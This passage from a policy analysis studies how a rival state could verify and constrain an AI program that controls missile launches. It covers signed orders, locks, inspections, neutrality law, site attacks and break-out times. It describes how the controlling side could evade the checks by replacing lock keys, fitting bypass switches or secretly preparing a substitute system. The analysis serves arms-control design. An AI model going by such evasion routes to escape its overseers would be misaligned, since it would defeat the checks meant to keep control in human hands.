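2. If the disclosed policy permits a strike, the rack writes a short order with the targets, a serial number and an expiry time, and signs it.
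3. A's command post adds its own signature, so that nobody who seizes the site can launch anything alone.
4. The lock checks both signatures and the expiry time, and makes sure that it has not seen the serial number before. If anything is wrong, it stays shut.

A secret code would be shorter than a signature, but the lock would need a copy of the code to check it. A owns the missiles, so it could extract the code from one of them and forge orders. To check signatures, the lock needs only a public key, which A could extract but not use to sign orders.

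Sending the signature takes time on a slow link. At 50 bits a second, a common 512-bit signature would take about 10 seconds. One of the new standard types, designed to resist future quantum computers, is at least 2,420 bytes long and would take about six and a half minutes. That delay would be far too long for defending a ship, but probably acceptable after a hit.

#### The precedent of permissive action links

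Coded locks on nuclear weapons go back to the early 1960s. Visitors to NATO bases had found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft, with a foreign pilot in the cockpit and one young American sentry beside the runway. American laboratories responded with permissive action links (PALs), devices that keep a weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Later versions disable the weapon after too many wrong codes or an attempt to bypass the lock.

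The US Joint Chiefs of Staff objected that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. The armed forces eventually accepted the locks, partly because they could then disperse weapons more widely without losing control of them.

Minuteman crews today also need a code from outside to enable their missiles. An officer quoted by Air Force Global Strike Command compares enabling the missile to cocking a pistol, and the crews still have to vote to launch afterward. Blair (2015), a former launch officer who became a researcher at Princeton, writes that until 1977 the unlock code was 00000000 and every crew knew it. The Air Force told Congress that nobody had ever used eight zeros to enable or launch the missile.

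The documents mostly support Blair. A 1973 technical manual instructed crews to keep the code switches at 00000000 under normal conditions, and the launch checklist had no step for entering another code. An official history of 1977 records a plan to remove the enabling code from the control centres, so the crews must have had it until then. The crews got real locks because the Air Force wanted to save on staff by letting one of the two officers sleep on duty, and needed a substitute for the second officer's oversight.

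This is discouraging for B, because a military that disliked its lock apparently left it open for years and nobody outside could tell. A could similarly defeat the lock by replacing the public key in its missiles with one of its own, or by fitting a bypass switch. To prevent this, B would have to inspect and seal the lock on every missile, and A would still have sole custody of the missiles between inspections.

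#### Why A's generals would object

American submarines were the last to get such locks. Their crews kept some technical ability to launch without an outside code until 1997, according to Knight-Boyle. Navies had a practical reason to resist the locks, because a submarine may be out of contact when its orders matter most. The Naval Submarine League's *On Crimson Tide* traces the pressure for change to supporters of land-based missiles in the late 1970s, and later to academics.

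A stronger objection from A's generals would be that a lock needing the guarded site's signature restrains A's own leaders, whereas a PAL increases leaders' power over a weapon by keeping it from everyone else. If B destroyed the site, A could not launch any of its missiles that still worked. That risk would worry A even though B would have no formal veto of the kind that paired machines can create.

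The locks would also bring technical risks. Aarne and Petrie describe a device with two processors, made by rival blocs, that locks down if their outputs differ. If a missile used this device, a fault in one processor could disable the missile without any action by B.

Several guarded sites would make the system more likely to survive an attack, if an order did not need signatures from all of them. Each squadron of 50 Minuteman missiles has five crews, and Knight-Boyle reports that the votes of two are enough to launch. A could likewise build five guarded sites and let any two sign an order. If each had an even chance of surviving an attack, at least two would survive 81% of the time, compared with 50% for a single site. But B would need guards at all five, and the chance that someone stole two keys would rise.

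A might also insist on a timer that opened the locks to national control after 12 hours without a signed message from the site. This would enforce the mixed rule described above, but A could secretly start the timer by unplugging the missiles' receivers. B would notice only if the missiles sent regular replies, which could reveal how many missiles A had or where they were. The site could combine the replies into one signal confirming that every missile had answered, but B would then learn immediately if A lost touch with even one.

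Signed orders look more practical for weapons that can get permission before they leave. A long-range drone could receive a signed mission with a target area and an expiry time over a cable at its base, and would not need the link again. Jamming the drone in flight would not stop the mission, and losing the guarded site would ground only the drones still waiting for orders. A could accept that risk more easily than the risk of a locked missile force. B would still have to make sure that the drone's own computer kept to the mission and that nobody replaced the lock in the hangar.

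## Attack, seizure and withdrawal in a crisis

Signed orders and locks help only while the guarded site exists and both sides still cooperate. In a crisis, the host or one of the rivals might seize the site, someone might attack it, or A might send B's inspectors home.

| Event | Loss | Who notices, and how fast | What the agreement could provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on the site | A loses its permissions to launch, and B loses its assurance | Both, within seconds, though identifying the attacker may take days | A distant second site, a promise not to attack, and a fallback rule for A's crews |
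| Seizure by the host or B | A loses the racks and perhaps the secrets in them | The guards, within minutes | Notice before any closure, and a way for A to erase its secrets |
| Expulsion of the inspectors by A | B loses its assurance, while A loses little | B, at once | A minimum time before A can put its forces under another system |

### The strikes on data centres in 2026

On 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near a third centre, in Bahrain, and damaged it. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), calls these strikes the first documented case of an armed force deliberately targeting commercial data centres. According to Lawfare, American and Israeli forces reportedly bombed at least two data centres on 5 March.

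The drones started fires in the UAE and cut the power, and the firefighting caused further damage. Services there were still disrupted eleven days later, according to Just Security's legal analysis *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers*. Kahn (2026) reports outages in banking and payments. Cloud companies divide each region into separate zones so customers can switch zones if one fails. Abuwasel (2026) writes in *The Legal and Policy Fallout from Data Center Strikes in the Middle East War* that the strikes badly impaired two of the three zones in the UAE and one in Bahrain. A would have the same problem if its spare rack were within range of the same drones.

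Iran's Revolutionary Guards claimed the attacks and said the centres supported American military and intelligence networks. Just Security found no public evidence that any armed force was using these buildings. RUSI's *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure* suggests another motive, which was to hurt Gulf allies of the United States and use up their air defences.

*The U.S.-Iran War* (Kudrin 2026) recounts that the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait all said they were not parties to the war, and that the UAE promised not to let anyone use its territory for attacks on Iran. This did not protect the UAE. These countries work closely with the American military, and some house large American bases, so they were more exposed than a neutral state chosen jointly by A and B would be. But A's racks would themselves be one side's military installation, and B would know exactly what the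 site did because its own people had inspected it, whereas Iran struck on a suspicion about what the buildings did.

The strikes also show how slowly the facts can emerge. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon confirmed the damage late the next day, and that it remained unclear whether the drone in Bahrain had been aimed at the data centre. A's command post, 3,000 km away, would lose the site's signal within seconds but could not tell from that whether the site had been bombed or a cable had been cut. If the site had been bombed, A might then take a day or more to work out whether B or somebody else was responsible.

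A and B can prepare for some of this. UNIDIR points out that the largest data centres can be the size of small cities and are extremely costly to protect against physical attack, but two racks fit in one room, which A and B could put underground. They could also promise not to attack the site. India and Pakistan made such a promise about each other's nuclear installations in 1988 and exchange lists of them every year. A should also watch B's guards, since their unexplained departure might be A's best warning of an attack.

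### Is the site a lawful target?

Under the laws of war, an armed force may attack an object only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage. Just Security considers the threshold for an effective contribution fairly low and counts powering military AI among the clear cases. The advantage must be judged case by case. An attacker in doubt about a building's use must treat it as civilian and may not bomb it to find out.

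A's site clearly contributes to military action, since it controls when A's missiles may be launched. The military advantage of destroying it depends on what A's crews would do without it. If they would hold fire, destroying the site would disarm A, which would be a very large advantage for B. If they would revert at once to national control, B would only be destroying the program that restrains A's generals. In that case, A could argue that destroying the site offers no military advantage that would make it a lawful target. This argument seems reasonable, but A would be unwise to rely on it, because an enemy might see an advantage in causing even brief confusion.

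The digital rights group SMEX takes the opposing view that data centres should not count as lawful targets, and it wants governments and companies to take precautions so that the centres do not become targets. That position is easier to defend for a data centre that stores bank records than for one that holds a launch policy.

A should in any case keep the racks out of commercial data centres. Just Security describes two views of a building that serves both soldiers and civilians. The United States and Israel treat the whole building as a military objective and do not weigh damage to the civilian parts separately. The International Committee of the Red Cross holds that an attacker must count that damage and try to reduce it. On either view, the host's citizens would be safer if A's racks were in a separate building, although an enemy would then have one less reason not to attack.

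### Can the host stay neutral?

If the site stands in a third country, an attacker must also consider that country's neutrality. The basic text is the *Hague Convention (V) Respecting the Rights and Duties of Neutral Powers* (1907), written for the age of the telegraph. These are its main rules for a case like A's:

- Neutral territory is inviolable (Article 1).
- States at war may not set up a wireless station "or other apparatus" there to communicate with their forces. Nor may they use one they built before the war for purely military purposes, unless it was open for public messages (Article 3).
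- The neutral state must not allow either of these things (Article 5).
- It need not stop the warring states from using telegraph and telephone cables that belong to it or to private owners (Article 8), but any restriction must apply equally to both sides (Article 9).
- If it uses force to protect its neutrality, that is not a hostile act (Article 10).

Read literally, these rules let A's messages cross the host's public network but forbid A's rack, because A installed it before the war, uses it only for military purposes, and sends permissions from it to its own command post. *The Law of Neutrality in Cyberspace* (2021) notes that the words "other apparatus" can cover computer equipment without an analogy to the telegraph.

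#### The strict reading

In a thesis on intelligence sharing, Coventry considers a very similar case, in which a state at war has an intelligence station in a neutral country. On the strict reading, the host must close the station and expel or intern its staff as soon as the war begins, however far away the fighting is. If it does not, the enemy may take countermeasures against the host, and Coventry finds strong arguments that the enemy may attack the station itself.

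Two manuals by groups of legal experts support this. The Tallinn Manual, on cyber operations, requires a neutral state to stop warring states from using computer infrastructure they own on its soil for military purposes. It limits the exception for cables to public networks such as the internet. The Harvard manual on air and missile warfare treats sending targeting data from neutral territory as a violation.

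The strict reading would be disastrous for A, because it would oblige the host to disarm A on the first day of the war. It would also affect B's guards, because B would be at war too and the convention requires a neutral to intern any troops it receives from the warring armies. Civilian guards, as in the Sinai, would at least avoid that rule.

#### The looser reading

Governments have rarely if ever followed the strict rule. Coventry points out that American intelligence facilities in Britain stayed open during the Vietnam War, as did those in Japan during the wars against Iraq in 1991 and 2003.

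Governments also differ on how much a neutral state must prevent. CCDCOE's *Neutrality*, a collection of government positions from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, includes the Czech Republic's view that a neutral must not let either side use any computer infrastructure on its territory for military purposes, apart from public networks. Austria repeats the 1907 ban almost word for word. Costa Rica requires less. It says a neutral must not knowingly allow hostile uses but need not stop the warring states from using its networks purely to communicate. But A's host could not plead ignorance, because it would have signed an agreement describing what the rack does.

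Other lawyers argue that the UN Charter has changed the old duties. Tang (2026) records the view that the Charter's system of collective security no longer permits mandatory neutrality. A more moderate view is that a state may help the victim of an unlawful attack and still stay out of the war. That would help A's host only if everyone agreed who the victim was, but A and B would each claim to be the victim, and Coventry notes that the UN Security Council has usually not named an aggressor.

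The host's best argument is probably that B agreed to the site and posted guards there, so B could hardly complain that it exists. The agreement should say that running the racks during a war does not breach the host's neutrality towards either side, and that this clause stays in force if A and B fight each other. But the clause would not bind B's allies, or a third country at war with A. Giving B an equivalent site would make the host more impartial, though Article 3 forbids both sides from having such installations.

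The strict reading fits the text better, especially for a computer that permits missile launches. The record of stations that stayed open is weak evidence of safety, because neither North Vietnam nor Iraq could have attacked a station in Britain or Japan. Iran could reach the Gulf states in 2026, and it attacked before the question of their neutrality was settled. If B has long-range weapons, a neutral government should assume that hosting A's racks makes it a target, whichever reading is right.

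### If the host or a rival seizes the site

A host could take control without sending soldiers. In the autumn of 2025, Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit from some of its cloud services. According to Just Security, the unit had reportedly stored intercepted phone conversations on Microsoft's infrastructure in the Netherlands. Cutting off A's racks would be more serious than cutting off an intelligence archive, because it would stop A's missiles.

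The new holder could withhold permissions but could not launch anything, because A's command post also signs every order. The guards would probably report a seizure within minutes. If the raiders cut them off first, the silence would still warn both governments, provided the site normally sent them a signal every few seconds.

The agreement should require the host to give notice before it closes the site, for a period longer than A's break-out time. If A needs 48 hours to install a substitute, 72 hours' notice would leave it a day to spare. The strict reading of neutrality law may not allow the host to wait that long. At sea, a neutral normally gives a warship of a state at war 24 hours to leave its port. If the host applied the same limit to A's racks, A would have no working system for the 24 hours after the site closed.

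A might also raid the site to recover its own racks. That would violate the host's territory, but for B the result would be much the same as an expulsion, since A would have its computers back without any guards.

### Who may wipe or destroy the hardware?

Either side may want the right to erase or destroy the racks in an emergency, A to keep its weights from a raider and B to stop A from using a system that B can no longer check. The website If Anyone Builds It, which proposes a treaty against artificial superintelligence, lists easier destruction as one benefit of gathering AI chips in declared buildings. Under its draft treaty, other countries might destroy the chips if a state persistently broke the rules. That penalty is meant for states developing a dangerous technology. If B had the same right over A's missile computer, it could disarm A by claiming that A had broken the rules.

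A can protect its secrets without destroying any chips. If the racks have no disks, A only has to cut the power and erase the keys kept in the enclosure for restarting the program. This takes a fraction of a second and leaves a raider with ordinary hardware and an encrypted file they can't read. Afterwards, A should have the right to load its own copy of the program without waiting for B's key, provided it accepts that B will treat the rack as unverified.

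Automatic erasure is risky even with careful triggers. The earlier estimate of one false double alarm in 400 years assumed that the sensors fail independently, but they would not near an explosion. The drone in Bahrain caused damage without a direct hit, and a near miss on A's site could crack the wall mesh, let in light and shake every instrument at once. The enclosure would then erase its keys even though the computers were undamaged.

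A hostile insider could do the same on purpose. Suppose B has ten guards at the site and any one of them can trigger the erasure. If each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of doing so, the chance that at least one does over ten years is

1 − 0.999^100 ≈ 9.5%

Requiring two of B's guards to act together would protect A against a single disturbed or bribed person, but not against an order from B's government, which both guards would presumably obey. A would be safe from such an order only if one of its own officers also had to approve.

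So only A should have the right to erase the racks, and B should be limited to announcing that it no longer vouches for them. The host needs neither power. A could still misuse its right by erasing evidence of a changed program just before an inspection, so the agreement could treat an unexplained erasure like an unexplained alarm, after which B insists on new boards.

### When the host stops cooperating: Iran

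Iran's dispute with the IAEA shows what happens to a monitoring system when the inspected state stops cooperating. The IAEA had extra cameras in Iran under the 2015 nuclear deal. From February 2021 the cameras kept recording, but Iran withheld the recordings. In June 2022 Iran ordered the removal of 27 cameras after the agency's board criticised it. Inspectors could still visit Iran's declared nuclear sites, but they had no continuous record of some work between visits, such as making parts for the centrifuges that enrich uranium.

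On 12 June 2025, Iran declared a new enrichment plant at Isfahan to the IAEA. Inspectors planned to visit it the next day, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). On 13 June, Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States later joined, and the visit never took place. Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in that campaign. Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports that the war that began in February 2026 also damaged nuclear facilities.

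In a confidential report of 13 November 2026, seen by Reuters, the IAEA told its members that it still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026), the only inspections in the previous quarter were at the undamaged Bushehr power plant, and the gap in the agency's knowledge had lasted about 18 months.

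The governments involved disagree about who is to blame for the disrupted inspections. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* that the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" on 19 November. The same day, Iran's ambassador said that blaming Iran confused cause and effect and punished the victim, according to *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (2026), a report by the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV. EconoTimes reports that Iran also cited its security and an American offer of rewards for information about its nuclear programme. If B had spies looking for A's radars, A might make a similar complaint about B's inspectors.

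The monitoring system kept some of its value after the inspectors lost access. The IAEA still has records of the material it measured before the bombing, and returning inspectors can compare them with what they find. Other governments could also tell from the refusal of access that something was wrong, but not whether Iran had moved its uranium to make a weapon or only to protect it from more bombs.

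After losing access, B would have much less to go on than nuclear inspectors do. An old measurement of a uranium stockpile still helps to estimate what a country could do next month, but A could load a different program within minutes of B's last inspection. A might also follow the example of Bushehr, where access has survived, by letting B keep its guards at one harmless site and calling this cooperation. If B bombs A, it should expect inspections to end, since no government is likely to readmit people who might be choosing the next targets.

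### How much warning B gets

Once the inspectors have left, B needs time to respond before A's forces are under another system. B's warning time is A's break-out time minus the time B needs to detect the change and decide what to do:

warning = break-out time − (detection + decision)

Suppose A needs 48 hours to install a substitute, and B needs 1 hour to detect this and 12 hours to decide how to respond. B then has 48 − 13 = 35 hours to send its bombers to other airfields, warn its allies or negotiate. If A can instead connect a substitute in half an hour, B gets no warning, and A's new system is running 12.5 hours before B's government decides.

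| A's preparations | Time left until A can switch | B's time to detect and decide | B's warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| A begins when it expels the inspectors | 48 hours | 13 hours | 35 hours |
| A has secretly done 40 hours of the work | 8 hours | 13 hours | None |
| A's crews hold fire for 12 hours, then come under national control | 12 hours | 13 hours | None |
| A has a substitute ready | 30 minutes | 13 hours | None |
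| A has a substitute ready, but B has planned its response | 30 minutes | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |

The 12-hour wait suggested earlier for a failed link ends an hour before a government this slow reaches a decision. B therefore has to decide faster or ask for a longer wait, which A has reason to refuse. Planning the response in advance saves the most time, but a government committed to reacting within 15 minutes is also likely to react to a false alarm.

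Secret preparation is the hardest problem for B, because B can't count the hours A spends preparing before the first visible sign. A already has the program and could buy another rack to run it on. According to the notes on the draft treaty in If Anyone Builds It, data centres with 10,000 H100s (an older Nvidia chip) are probably easy to find, it is unclear whether those with 1,000 are, and those with fewer than 100 are likely to be difficult. A's newer chips are more powerful, but a single rack would still be at the difficult end of that range.

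B would do better to concentrate on the missiles. If they accept only orders signed by the guarded site, A has to replace the key in each missile's lock before another computer can command that missile. Suppose A has 240 missiles and 20 trained teams, and a team needs four hours to replace one key. Replacing all the keys would take 240 × 4 ÷ 20 = 48 hours. But the first 20 missiles would be ready after four hours, and 20 may be enough to start a war. If B needs 13 hours to detect the work and decide how to respond, those missiles would have been ready for nine hours by then. The agreement could limit the number of teams and require A to keep the tools in a guarded store, although B would have trouble showing that A had not made a second set.

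Keeping the racks in A with resident inspectors seemed the most plausible arrangement for a missile force, but it gives B the shortest warning. If A expels the inspectors, it still has the racks and needs only to load another program. A can be delayed only if the enclosure erases the signing key when A opens it and the missiles reject every other key, but then an accidental erasure could disarm A for two days.

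### Does hardware held abroad make leaving costly?

Harack and colleagues think a state's commitment becomes more credible when the state keeps valuable computers abroad that it would lose by leaving. This is plausible for large data centres, where the loss could run to billions of dollars. If B seized such a centre, A would be poorer but could still defend itself.

Losing two racks would do little to deter A from breaking the agreement. With the invented values used earlier, counting their loss as another 5 raises the chance of war at which A breaks a perfectly monitored agreement only from 20% to 25%. The delay before A has a substitute would hurt it more. But A faces the same delay if B seizes or bombs the site, and B can attack during that delay without fearing retaliation.

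B's temptation can be estimated in the same way. Let *r* be the chance that A can still reply. Suppose that attacking gains B 20 if A cannot reply and costs it 100 if A can. An attack then benefits B when

20 × (1 − *r*) > 100 × *r*

which means when *r* is below about 17%. If A's missiles depend on a single site and B has a 90% chance of destroying it, *r* is 10% and the attack pays. Five sites don't necessarily solve this. If A needs signatures from two of them and B has a 90% chance against each, at least two survive only 8% of the time. If one signature is enough, at least one site survives 41% of the time, but a single stolen key would then be more dangerous.

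Letting the crews revert to national control after 12 hours helps more. If there is an 80% chance that enough missiles survive the wait, A can reply when the site survives (10%) or when the site is destroyed but the missiles survive (0.9 × 0.8 = 72%). That gives A an 82% chance of being able to reply, so B would lose far more than it gained by attacking. But the same rule means A loses less by leaving, because it only has to wait 12 hours. A and B therefore can't make A lose a lot by leaving without also making A easier to disarm.

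For missiles, the danger of a first strike seems to matter more than the danger of quick withdrawal. An agreement that A can leave in 12 hours is weak, but one that lets B win a war by bombing one building would be dangerous for both, since A would know this and might leave or attack early in a crisis. A could also put only some of its weapons under the agreement, perhaps its land-based missiles, and leave out its submarines. B could then not disarm A by attacking the site, but it would have no assurance about the submarines.
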